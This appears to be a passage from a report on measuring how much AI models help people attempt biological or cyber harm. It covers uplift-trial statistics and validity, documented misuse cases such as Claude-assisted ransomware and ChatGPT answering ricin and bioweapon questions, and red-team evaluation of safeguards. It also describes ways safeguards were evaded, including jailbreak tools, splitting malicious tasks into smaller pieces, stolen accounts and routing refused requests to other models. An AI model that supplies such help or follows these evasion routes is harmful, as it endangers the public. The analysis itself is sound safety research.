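The deadline also matters because participants could not start the last task until session 23 of 39, so anyone who reached its milestone near the end had little time to finish. Hong and colleagues argue that people who have got further are more likely to succeed eventually. That is plausible, and it means an eight-week trial could underestimate the danger from someone who can keep working for a year. But a person who has followed bad advice to a dead end may not be much closer to success than someone who never started.

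In the hacking challenges, Claude Code largely removed the difficulty of finishing, because the user only had to start it and it carried out the later steps. A novice in a laboratory still has to do the bench work. More accurate models could help people like the 31 who assembled DNA with the wrong pieces or method, but may be less help to people like the 17 who had a workable combination and still did not finish.

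## What can go wrong in an uplift experiment

Two well-run uplift trials can produce different results because one gave people more time, paid them differently, or let the comparison group see AI summaries in a search engine. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 53 experts they had contacted about what goes wrong in these studies. The interviewees discussed 16 studies with a median of 110 participants, and did not expect to publish three of them. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the companies' own trials may have problems that the interviews missed.

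### Three kinds of validity

Paskov and colleagues sort the problems by the kind of validity they threaten. Construct validity means that an experiment measures what it claims to measure. A trial of attack planning lacks it if graders reward long, fluent answers. Internal validity means that access to AI caused the difference between the groups. If people in the comparison group secretly used AI, the difference will be smaller than the true effect. External validity means that the result holds for other people, tasks and models. A finding about Boston undergraduates in 2025 may not apply to a terrorist group in 2027.

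Improving one kind of validity often weakens another. If participants work for two hours in a supervised room, researchers can be fairly sure who used AI, but few real projects are done that way. An eight-week trial is more realistic, but participants have more chances to cheat or quit, and companies have time to change their models.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds a fourth kind, statistical conclusion validity, or whether the data are strong enough to support the conclusion. Paskov and colleagues left it out because their interviewees' complaints concerned the other three. It may be the weakest of the four in trials of dangerous skills, because success is rare and the groups are small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies including an Anthropic laboratory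 trial with a sample of eight and another Anthropic trial that divided 30 experts among three groups.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 5% of novices succeed at a task without AI, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

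where p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with AI. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. Here n is 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430, so the whole trial needs about 860 people.

The trial by Hong and colleagues was smaller, with about 76 people per group and a 6.6% success rate without AI. By the same formula, the true success rate with AI would have had to reach about 22% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would probably have missed a near doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that it had only 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

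The original calculation was correct, but it started from optimistic guesses that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With a one-sided test at the 5% level and 90% power, those figures give about 75 people per group. A two-sided test would have required about 90. The one-sided test suits a trial meant only to test whether AI helps.

Hong and colleagues' worst guess was that 58.5% of the internet group would manage DNA assembly, when only 18.4% did. Parry and colleagues collected more accurate forecasts, but they began in August 2025, when the trial was nearly over. Planning around the median forecasts of 12% and 27% would have required about 115 people per group. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected 8% and 16%, which would have required about 280 per group. Surveying forecasters before choosing the sample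 size would cost little, and a larger pilot would be better still.

### "No significant difference" and "no difference"

A non-significant result does not rule out a real effect. In the laboratory trial, the AI group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the control group's, with a 95% interval of very roughly −9 to +6 points. The data are therefore compatible with AI having lowered the completion rate, left it unchanged, or nearly doubled it.

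*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends an equivalence test for anyone who wants to claim that a model gives no meaningful help. Researchers state in advance the largest effect they could tolerate, which has to come from a threat model, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger. By a rough calculation, the laboratory trial would rule out an increase of ten percentage points but not one of three.

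Reflection AI ran a small trial of its Beam model in which participants planned the reconstruction of a virus, on paper only, with help from either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The company wrote that, because the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, it could only conclude that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". But a small sample with an outlier is weak evidence for any conclusion, including that one. Comparing two models can also show at most which one helps more, and both might help a great deal.

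Small groups can also produce false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as the AI group's performance divided by the comparison group's. When nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model has given people a new capability. But if 5% of people can succeed without AI, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that nobody in a comparison group of 20 will succeed.

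Researchers disagree about whether to guard more against false positives or missed dangers. *Principles and Guidelines* asks for a p-value below 0.005 before anyone makes a new claim about AI's effects, because false positives would set a bad precedent in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the 5% significance level but ask for 95% power because they worry about missing dangers, as OpenAI did after its trial. In the example of a rise from 5% to 10%, either rule increases the number of participants needed per group from 430 to somewhat over 700.

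For decisions about safeguards, Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument, because a company can loosen a safeguard after a false alarm but can't undo an attack. But whether a study meets their standard depends on the size of the effect it is designed to detect. They give the example of a fivefold increase. Detecting an increase of that size, from 5% to 25%, with 95% power takes about 76 people per group, so a trial the size of Active Site's could meet the standard and still miss a doubling.

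### The tasks and the people

Construct validity depends first on the task. One interviewee who was designing a hacking study worried that nobody would have reason to care about uplift measured on an unrealistic practice network. Another pointed out that researchers must restrict participants to a few routes to harm to make a study feasible, so finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on others.

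The task must also be harmless, so performance on it may not predict performance on a dangerous one well. Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing every task by features such as the expertise and materials it requires, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. This would help researchers choose among harmless tasks, but it can't confirm that any of them predicts uplift on the dangerous task, because nobody is allowed to run the experiment on that one. A correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the two tasks would also pass under their example protocol, even though it leaves about 94% of the variation unexplained.

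Recruitment has a similar problem, because researchers can't recruit actual terrorists. Most of the studies discussed in the interviews recruited whoever was easy to reach through partner organisations, social media or direct invitations. In the laboratory trial, 81% of participants were undergraduates, and they received hourly pay plus a bonus for completing the study protocol. They were probably less determined than someone planning an attack. They may also have learned faster than a typical member of the public, so it would be wrong to treat their results as a lower bound for everyone.

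Participants' skill with AI complicates both recruitment and analysis. The interviewee from an AI company expected that a person who had never used a chatbot would gain little from it, but might succeed at the same task after six months of practice. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of AI training before assigning the groups. This kept the groups comparable, but the trial didn't show how people with no training, or with far more, would have done. Researchers could vary the amount of training within a trial, but *Principles and Guidelines* estimates that testing whether one factor changes the effect of another takes about four times as many people. In the 5% to 10% example, the total would grow from about 860 people to more than 3,400.

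### Keeping a comparison group without AI

A patient in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get hold of the drug. A participant in the control group of an uplift trial can open a chatbot on a phone. If a share c of the comparison group uses AI as fully as the AI group does, the measured difference shrinks to

(1 − c) × (p₁ − p₀)

If people in the control group cheat by using the model, it looks safer than it is. When 30% of them cheat, a true rise of five percentage points appears as 3.5, and the experiment needs about 970 people per group instead of about 430 to detect it.

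In the laboratory trial, participants worked only during sessions, on supplied laptops and phones, and the two groups worked in separate spaces. In exit surveys, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use, in no more than a quarter of their sessions. Even if those four had used AI as much as the other group, the difference between the groups would have shrunk by only about 5%. The surveys rely on honest answers, but contamination on this scale can't explain the result.

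Some experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested an amnesty at the end of a study, so that participants could admit to breaking the rules without penalty. But excluding those participants afterwards could make the comparison group look more able than it was, because the people who cheat may be the ones who were struggling. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing the data both with and without the four participants, and reached the same conclusions each way.

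Hourly pay, which Zhang and colleagues also used, reduces the temptation to cheat but gives both groups less reason to persist.

Even if nobody cheats, researchers have to decide whether the group working without AI can see the AI summaries that search engines now show. Hong and colleagues blocked the summaries, which gives an estimate of what AI adds in total. A regulator needs that estimate to judge how much the danger has grown since before chatbots. To decide about a new model, a regulator needs to know what a chatbot adds to an ordinary search today, which researchers can estimate by leaving the summaries on. This effect will usually be smaller. A trial with three groups could supply both estimates.

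Participants also know whether they have AI, and this can change how they behave. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) reports that one pilot participant quit after learning they were in the group without AI. The researchers therefore did not tell participants in the main study that it compared groups or investigated AI tools. Such secrecy is feasible for a programming task of about two hours but would be much harder to maintain for eight weeks.

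If discouraged people leave the comparison group and researchers analyse only those who stay, the groups are no longer comparable. Hong and colleagues counted everyone who dropped out as not having completed the tasks. This preserves the random assignment, but the results then can't distinguish discouragement from lack of ability. That is an error in a trial of a model's technical ability, which should try to remove the effect of expectations. A trial of what people do when they have AI should include that effect, because a real novice may also start a project only because a chatbot makes it seem possible.

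### Choices that raise or lower the result

The design choices in the table can bias the difference between the two groups' success rates because they can affect one group more than the other. Most of them could make the difference either larger or smaller. A choice that changes both rates equally does not bias the difference. Supplying all the laboratory materials, for instance, probably helped both groups.

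| Design choice | Why measured uplift could be too low | Why it could be too high |
|---|---|---|
| Paid students stand in for attackers | They may give up on a model that a determined person would keep questioning | A determined person without AI would also search harder |
| Harmless tasks stand in for dangerous ones | The simplified version may leave out steps where AI would help | Models may know harmless procedures better, and refuse less |
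| A few hours of AI training | Practised users might get more from the same model | Many real novices have had no training |
| A fixed time limit | People whom AI has brought further may run out of time | AI that only saves time looks as if it gives people new abilities |
| Scores for partial progress | Broad steps hide help within a step | Early steps count even if they lead nowhere |
| AI blocked for the comparison group | Some people use it anyway | Real novices now see AI answers in ordinary searches |

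Partial-progress scores are tempting because final success is rare. When about half of the participants pass a step, a trial can detect a much smaller relative improvement than when one in 20 does. Even then, a two-sided test would have needed about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 13.5-point rise in success at growing cells.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends separately measuring how well people find information, plan, troubleshoot, carry out the physical work and recover from failure. Recovery deserves more attention than it gets, because a real attacker can try again. Scores on individual steps are better for detecting whether AI helps at all, while completion of the whole task is a better measure of whether that help is dangerous.

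Researchers should fix the passing marks in advance so that they can't choose marks that give the result they want. After their trial had ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because the quantity of materials they had supplied made the higher mark unrealistic. They did not yet know which group had produced which samples, so they could not have made the change to favour either group.

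### What readers need to know

An interviewee complained that it is often impossible to tell from a company's published report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or drew up a plan. Vaccaro and colleagues tabulated nine public evaluations and found no sample size for four of them. Data had been shared for only one, OpenAI's 2024 trial.

Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold some details, such as the exact task or the most useful answers. They have less reason to withhold the number of participants, the time limit or the spread of the scores, because these would not help an attacker. The experts proposed giving different readers different levels of detail, so that a security-cleared reviewer could see the task while the public saw the design and the statistics.

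*Principles and Guidelines* offers a one-sentence template that makes researchers state a study's limits. For the laboratory trial, it would read roughly as follows: among 153 novices in the Boston area, access to mid-2025 models without safety classifiers changed completion of three laboratory tasks by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval about −9 to +6) over eight weeks, compared with an internet connection without AI. A company that can't fill in the template from its own trial should not use the result to argue that a model is safe.

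The template also helps with a confusion that one interviewee described. Researchers usually measure how well people use a model now, but a company deciding on a release needs to know how well people will use it after years of practice. No single trial measures that, and people can easily mistake a low result now for evidence that the result will still be low years later.

### Results that age

Paskov and colleagues consider only one of the nine problems in the interviews specific to language models, which is that the models being tested can change during the experiment. This happened in the laboratory trial, where the AI group gained access to GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, before the trial ended on August 22. Everyone in the group got the new models at the same time, so the comparison with the internet group remained fair. But the result applies to a changing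 collection of models, and someone who failed at a task in July did not have GPT-5.

A greater difficulty is that the models are old by the time anyone reads the results. Four new leading models came out during the trial, according to an account by one of the people who ran it, published by METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems. A team of four spent more than a year setting up the trial, and the results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. The participants also become less representative of current novices, since people who have used chatbots for another year may get more from the same model.

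The account proposes additional trials about twice a year to check whether the cheaper tests companies run at each release still predict what people can do. If a trial finds a danger, the company can strengthen the safeguards on a model it hosts, but this doesn't work for open-weight models. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with the 860 people in the earlier example would cost almost $11 million, though the actual cost would be lower because most of the costs are fixed. According to the account, skilled staff, especially for operations, are scarcer than money.

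### How far the remedies go

The quickest way to update an old trial is to put its participants' questions to a newer model, as SecureBio and RAND did with the DNA assembly task. This shows whether the newer model still makes the mistakes that misled participants in 2025. It works best for a participant's first message, because later messages respond to the old model's replies. It can't show whether a person would have followed the newer model's advice or carried it out correctly.

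Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores and using human trials only for spot checks. The statistical method is simple, but there are too few data to support it. Their table has only nine uplift figures, from five sets of experiments with different tasks, and no set provides more than three. Benchmarks had also led many people to expect a large effect in the laboratory trial, which did not find one. A prediction of high uplift could be a useful reason to run a new trial, but researchers should not skip a trial because the predicted uplift is low.

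Shared libraries of standard tasks would make studies easier to compare and save each team from inventing its own tasks. They would also make it easier to notice if a company had chosen an easy test. But once solutions circulate, the comparison group can look them up and models may learn them in training, so a library would need a private set of tasks and regular replacements.

Simulating participants can reveal some faults before a study begins. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a system in which language models act as participants in a planned study and another model then lists errors in the questions and gaps in the design. This could reveal an ambiguous instruction in a written planning task. Simulation would be a poor way to estimate how many novices will succeed, because a language model can draw on far more biology than the people it imitates. The laboratory trial showed how much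 an inflated estimate can damage a study.

If a company freezes a model version, promising not to alter or withdraw it during a study, the model won't change partway through. The results will still become outdated, but frozen versions could make old results more useful. If a 2027 trial gave one group the newest model and another group the frozen model from a 2025 trial, the difference between the groups would show how much models had improved. Comparing the second group with the people who used that model in 2025 would give a rougher estimate of how much people had improved at using models. Anyone can store an open-weight model and test it again later, but researchers can retest a closed model only if the company keeps it available.

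## Records of actual misuse

Records of misuse concern people who chose their own goals, some of whom meant to do harm, whereas volunteers in a trial are paid to do harmless tasks. The records can therefore provide evidence about who tries to cause harm and whether anyone succeeds.

Each kind of record covers a different part of a case. An AI company can read what a user typed and what the model answered, but rarely learns what the user did next. A security firm investigating a break-in can see the damage, but usually has to infer AI's part from files the intruder left behind. Police can seize devices and question suspects, but only the suspects they find, and a defendant may have reasons to exaggerate or play down a chatbot's role. Only the AI company's usage logs include people who asked once and gave up.

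The same four questions apply to every case: what skill the person had, what the AI supplied, whether the person could have done the same thing without the AI, and whether the attempt worked. Investigators nearly always have to answer the third question by judgement because there is no control group.

### Two groups who leaned on Claude

In August 2025, Anthropic described a seller in the UK who had been offering ransomware on criminal forums since at least January. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Packages cost between $400 and $1,200. Claude had helped write the encryption, the features for avoiding detection and the customers' control panel.

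Anthropic wrote that the seller did not appear able to build the complex parts or fix problems without AI. Its announcement, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), described the seller more mildly as having "only basic coding skills". The difference matters because someone with basic coding skills can at least run a program and notice when it fails.

Both descriptions are largely inferences from what the seller asked Claude to do, and a company can't see the problems a user solves without its model. Heavy reliance on AI is therefore weak evidence that a person lacks skill. The same Anthropic report describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well and still relied heavily on Claude to write malicious software.

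Criminals sold ransomware to one another before chatbots existed, so a buyer with a few hundred dollars didn't need this seller. AI may have changed who could become a seller. Anthropic judged the software capable but did not report any sales or victims, and the prices are only asking prices.

Another case in the report has better evidence that the users had little skill. North Korean workers used false identities to get remote programming jobs at technology companies, and their pay helped fund the country's weapons programmes. Some asked Claude how to use an email program or what a smiley meant, and they could not build basic parts of a web page without step-by-step help. About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with holding a job, so the scheme seems to have worked for at least some of them.

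North Korea had previously run such schemes with workers who had trained for years at elite universities. AI probably let it use people without that training. The case provides little evidence about safeguards, however, because the workers mostly wanted ordinary programming help, which a chatbot has no reason to refuse.

### The intruder with 600 firewalls

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has the best evidence on what a low-skilled attacker could and couldn't do. A Russian-speaking intruder, probably one person or a small group, broke into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. The intruder had left attack plans, program code and victims' data on a server that anyone could open, so Amazon could read the intruder's own notes, including those about failed attempts.

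Amazon rated the intruder's skill as low to medium. At least two commercial AI models supplied step-by-step plans, scripts and advice on moving through a victim's network. The intruder could run standard tools but could not debug a failed attack or adapt when conditions differed from the plan. When an organization had fixed its known flaws, the intruder usually moved on to an easier target.

The 600 compromised devices are probably the campaign's weakest evidence of what AI contributed. The intruder got in through weak passwords on devices exposed to the internet, and programs that try common passwords on thousands of machines are much older than chatbots. In some cases, several of the devices belonged to the same organisation. AI may have mattered more once the intruder was inside, where the attack required more decisions. The intruder stole complete sets of login credentials from multiple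 organisations and targeted their backups. Attackers often target backups before deploying ransomware, but Amazon did not report that any ransomware followed.

Amazon thinks a campaign of this size would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team. This is plausible, but nobody has tested how far a similar person would get with the same free tools and no AI. The pattern does match RAND's hacking trial, where AI helped novices more with starting than with finishing.

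### Stronger cases later in 2026

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, includes the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". One example is a French-speaking activist who, working alone, attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist used a previously undocumented flaw against at least four websites, copied about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, and published a search engine for looking up people connected to a political movement.

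The attack worked, and it went further than the firewall campaign because it did not depend only on known weaknesses. It is weaker evidence about non-experts because Anthropic does not establish what the attacker could do before using Claude. Anthropic presents the case as AI turning low-level activists into serious attackers, but the facts fit both a good programmer with no hacking experience and an experienced hacker. Anthropic also warns that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. For the same reason, investigators can't work out an attacker's skill from the result.

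The activist ran the campaign for a month on access keys stolen from paying customers. Identity checks and account bans do little to stop someone who uses other people's accounts. Theft can therefore weaken the barrier at the reach link as well.

Job titles are also a poor guide to skill. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that found unknown flaws in a major security product were undergraduates, but they were studying computing and communications engineering, and one had interned at a security company.

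A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The group already had hardware and relevant expertise, so Claude took the place of software engineers. The members test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic learned the outcome partly because they came back for help. Users whose projects succeed have less reason to tell the chatbot, so company logs may record failures more often than successes.

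### Scientists as a contrast

The September report also covers five cases of biological research by working scientists. Anthropic was concerned because the work could help either medicine or weapons, and because the scientists had evaded its rules on access, but it does not claim that they intended harm. Anthropic did not block all five cases.

| Research | What happened to the requests | What Claude supplied |
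|---|---|---|
| Funding application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Filters blocked them, and the scientists' software platform later sent such requests to other models | Editing of later documents |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Filters confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | Mostly clerical help with data analysis, ideas and study design |
| Funding application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Filters did not block them | A complete draft in about an hour |
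| Molecules from animal venom | Largely unimpeded | Help with a catalogue and with software for improving the molecules |
| Redesign of toxins | Largely unimpeded | Help with computer-based design and progress reports |

The filters let the last three through partly because Anthropic had built them to keep knowledge of known biological weapons from novices. These cases show that experts can still get a good deal of help despite a safeguard designed to stop novices, but they aren't evidence that the filters failed at their intended task.

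For these scientists, AI mainly saved time on work they could have done themselves. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says that in organisations with existing laboratories, AI amplifies expertise instead of replacing it (Digi24, a Romanian news site, citing The Guardian). A novice needs the model to supply missing ability, which is harder than saving an expert time. But saving an expert a month may be more dangerous than giving a novice a plan they can't carry out.

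Anthropic called the help in the bird flu case limited. Its assessment is useful because it had read the conversations, but it had no comparison group and had a stake in the conclusion.

### What users asked ChatGPT

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. The newspaper's sources included current and former employees of AI companies, and OpenAI said most of the requests concerned poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*).

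Antena 3's *WSJ*, a Romanian account of the investigation, adds that OpenAI employees thought some answers were simple enough for a high-school student interested in biology. Experts in biology and counterterrorism later judged some of the answers lethally accurate. Some users had asked about spreading pathogens through the air, and one had asked how to make a measles outbreak resistant to the vaccine. Another received detailed instructions for making ricin and then talked about wanting to kill their parents. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not alert the police, which no federal law required it to do.

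OpenAI replied that its safeguards had become "significantly stronger" and that it trains its models to refuse such requests, according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it notifies the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The ricin case is hard to reconcile with that rule, since the user had named intended victims and received instructions. OpenAI may have judged the threat not credible or not imminent.

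The investigation also raises doubts about OpenAI's risk rating. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, yet OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because that could block health researchers. The concern for researchers is legitimate, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI lowered the rating.

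These conversations are good evidence that the answer link failed for some ordinary accounts, but they leave the other questions open. Realitatea's *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș* notes that the newspaper could not tell whether the users were making real attempts or testing the chatbot's limits. The remark about a high-school student refers to how easy the written instructions were to follow, and nobody has reported that a user carried them out. The experts' review, as reported, also did not compare the answers with what a search engine or a library would provide. Pearl's article suggests that reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models.

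"Hundreds" also doesn't tell us the rate. If 500 of a chatbot's 500 million users asked about such weapons, the rate would be one in a million. But the 500 would include curious people and testers, and would omit anyone the company failed to notice. To estimate how often the safeguards failed, we would also need to know how many of the 500 were refused.

### Use of a chatbot and help from a chatbot

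Indian police investigated an alleged plot in 2025 in which a doctor and others used chatbots and AI search tools to look for information on making ricin. Investigators suspected the group planned to use kitchen utensils. Digi24 reports that it is unclear whether the AI's answers contributed anything.

The case is therefore evidence that suspects sought help from AI, but not that AI helped. A doctor has scientific training, although not necessarily the kind this task requires. Information about ricin was in print long before chatbots, and an AI search tool may return much the same pages as an ordinary search. To show that AI contributed, investigators would have to match the suspects' steps to the answers they received and rule out other sources they had already read.

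As chatbots spread, more offenders will have used one, just as they will have used a search engine. If 40% of all adults use chatbots and 40% of people arrested for some crime had used one, the arrest figure alone does not show that chatbots cause the crime.

A company's record of possible misuse can stay hidden. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned a user's account in June 2025, after its systems detected possible misuse, but did not refer the user to the police. The user later became the suspect in a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, and the ban became public only after the attack. Without the attack, the ban would probably have stayed unpublished, like many others. The ban doesn't establish that ChatGPT helped with the shooting.

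### The missing denominator

The number of cases that a company publishes can be written as

R = N × d × s

where N is the number of attempts at misuse, d the share the company detects and s the share of detected cases it publishes. Outsiders see only R. Ten published cases could come from 100 attempts, if the company detects half and publishes a fifth of those. They could also come from 10,000 attempts, with 5% detected and 2% of those published.

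Both d and s vary with skill, probably in opposite directions. Anthropic remarks that users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, while skilled users make their requests look harmless. The firewall intruder, too, was visible in such detail because he or she was careless. Novices are therefore easier to detect, but the cases that get published tend to be the impressive ones. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found.

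In a hypothetical example, 1,000 novices and 100 experts misuse a model, a ratio of ten to one. The company detects 20% of the novices and 2% of the experts, so its files contain 200 novices and two experts, a ratio of 100 to one. It then publishes both expert cases and the eight most interesting novice cases, so the public sees a ratio of four to one.

A rising number of reports is weak evidence of rising misuse, because a company that builds a better detector or hires more investigators will find more cases even if the true number stays the same. The company can separate better detection from rising misuse by running its old detector on new conversations for a while.

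A company could estimate the attempts it misses with a method that biologists use to count wild animals. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ accounts, and m accounts appear in both, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose that automatic filters find 60 accounts, investigators following outside tips find 40, and 20 are in both groups. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 20 = 120, which leaves 40 accounts that neither search found. If careless users are easier to find by either method, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low, but a lower bound would still be more useful than no estimate.

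Such an estimate would still cover only one company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* says that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and is not always limited to one model. The firewall intruder used at least two models, and the platform in the chikungunya case passed refused requests to competitors. A company can therefore count a refusal in its log as a success for its safeguards even when the user gets the answer elsewhere.

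If stricter safeguards push users from hosted models to open-weight ones, whose developers have no log of their use, recorded misuse will fall even if actual misuse does not. A Chinese researcher described in Anthropic's report was already running a private model alongside Claude while building targeting software.

Companies also decide what to disclose. A threat report can show that a company is vigilant and may also advertise its model's capabilities. Anthropic wrote in September that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously shared evidence of potential misuse of its platform for biological weapons. A newspaper had made the requests to ChatGPT public two months earlier.

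### What a useful record would contain

Public records of incidents currently omit much of the information needed to answer the four questions. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, is a short AI-written summary of the Wall Street Journal's findings, so counting such entries would mean counting news stories. The summary omits how many people asked, that most of the requests concerned poisons, and that the users may have been testing the chatbot.

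| Subject | What to record |
|---|---|
| Skill | Education, work and earlier projects, from sources other than the conversations, with the investigator's confidence |
| AI's contribution | Each step of the project, with its source: a model, a website, another person or the user's own knowledge |
| Effort | Models used, messages sent, days spent, refusals met and what the user did after each one |
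| Alternative | What a person of similar skill finds in the same time without AI |
| Outcome | Whether the project worked, who checked, and on what date |
| Detection | How the case came to light, and how many similar accounts the company reviewed and banned in that period |

Some published records of misuse already show how well safeguards worked and how far harmful material spread. In one case from September, Anthropic reported that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user, but that its safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work into smaller pieces. For influence campaigns, Anthropic uses an existing six-step scale to rate how far the material spread. One network published at least 8,913 articles but reached only the second step, because few real people engaged with them. A similar scale for hacking could run from a plan on paper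 to lasting damage.

The outcome is the hardest entry to fill in. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, which deals with abuse linked to China, says the company could not verify whether a government body had used a tool that one user discussed with ChatGPT. Police and security firms are more likely to know, so a record needs contributions from them as well as from AI companies. It should also allow "unknown" as an entry, because readers may take a blank to mean either failure or success.

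Researchers can test after the fact whether a user could have found the same information without AI. For a sensitive case, a few vetted people with training similar to the user's could search without AI for as many hours as the user spent, and stop before acting on what they found. If they found all of the information in an afternoon, the case would be poor evidence of uplift, however alarming the conversation was.

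Much of the record would have to stay confidential to protect victims, innocent users and the details of attacks. A company could give the full version to a regulator and publish only the totals. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026 would require developers to report safety incidents involving biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to an article titled *Wall Street Journal* on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. The bill would give companies less freedom to choose which cases the government hears about, but it would not reveal attempts that they never detect. Each report would also need a follow-up months later, because seven days is often too short to learn whether an attempt worked.

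## From evidence to a judgement of accessibility

A company deciding whether to release a model rarely has a study that follows the same people from the first request to the finished harm. One experiment may measure what novices achieve with a model without safeguards, and another how often people get past the safeguards, so someone has to combine the results.

### Combining two results

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of novices succeed at a harmful task without AI and 4% succeed with an unguarded model. In a separate test, 30% of novices get past the safeguards. If those 30% do as well as users of the unguarded model, and everyone else does as well as people without AI, the overall success rate is

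0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.9%

With the safeguards, 19 of 1,000 novices would succeed, compared with 40 using the unguarded model and 10 without AI. The uplift therefore falls from fourfold to 1.9-fold. The safeguards prevent 21 of the 30 extra successes, or 70%, which is the same as the share of people they stop.

This calculation assumes that the people who get past the safeguards are average, but they are probably more persistent and able than the rest. Suppose that the 300 people who get past include six of the ten who would have succeeded without AI. If AI quadruples everyone's chances, 24 of the 300 succeed, along with four of the other 700, for a total of 28. The safeguards then prevent only 12 of the 30 extra successes. If the 300 include all ten, the safeguards prevent none, even though they stop 70% of users.

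Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth. Hong and colleagues switched off the classifiers in their laboratory trial, and the jailbreaking studies included no laboratory work, so neither shows whether people who are good at getting past safeguards are also good at laboratory tasks. Researchers could find out by running a trial with the safeguards on and recording whether each participant got past them and whether they completed the task.

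The calculation also assumes that the 700 people the safeguards stop go back to working without AI. If 200 of them switch to a weaker open-weight model that gives them a 2% chance, the original total rises from 19 to 21.

### Whether a jailbroken model helps as much

A third assumption is that a jailbroken model is as useful as an unguarded one. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a small trial that tested this. Twenty-four people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience had up to 16 hours, over two or three days, to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak.

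The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, and the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. If the same were true in the invented example, the 300 people who got past the safeguards would have a 1% chance of success instead of 4%, and the overall rate would be 1%, the same as without AI.

Relying on that would be a mistake, because with eight people in each group, the trial would probably have missed any benefit of the jailbreak smaller than about 1.5 standard deviations. Participants also had technical trouble with the tool at first, so Anthropic gave them an extra day. Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks weaken a model as much. Later work by Zhu and colleagues supports this warning, since their strongest attack reduced a newer model's accuracy by just 2%.

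### A safety case, step by step

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated setting. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for an imaginary company whose model, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm.

The company first chooses a threshold, such as a maximum number of expected deaths a year. Most companies describe risk levels in words, so this usually means translating those words into a number. The aim is for the model with safeguards to pose no more risk than a weaker model that the company would have been willing to release without them.

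Next, a red team measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards, using harmful requests that experts consider representative of the whole project. The testers should be better than novices at getting past safeguards, and the company pays them for success. They must not own shares in the company, since they would then profit from a release. They can use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks for sale on black markets.

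Account bans would keep interrupting this work, so the company doesn't ban the testers. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that figure for illegal methods the team can't use.

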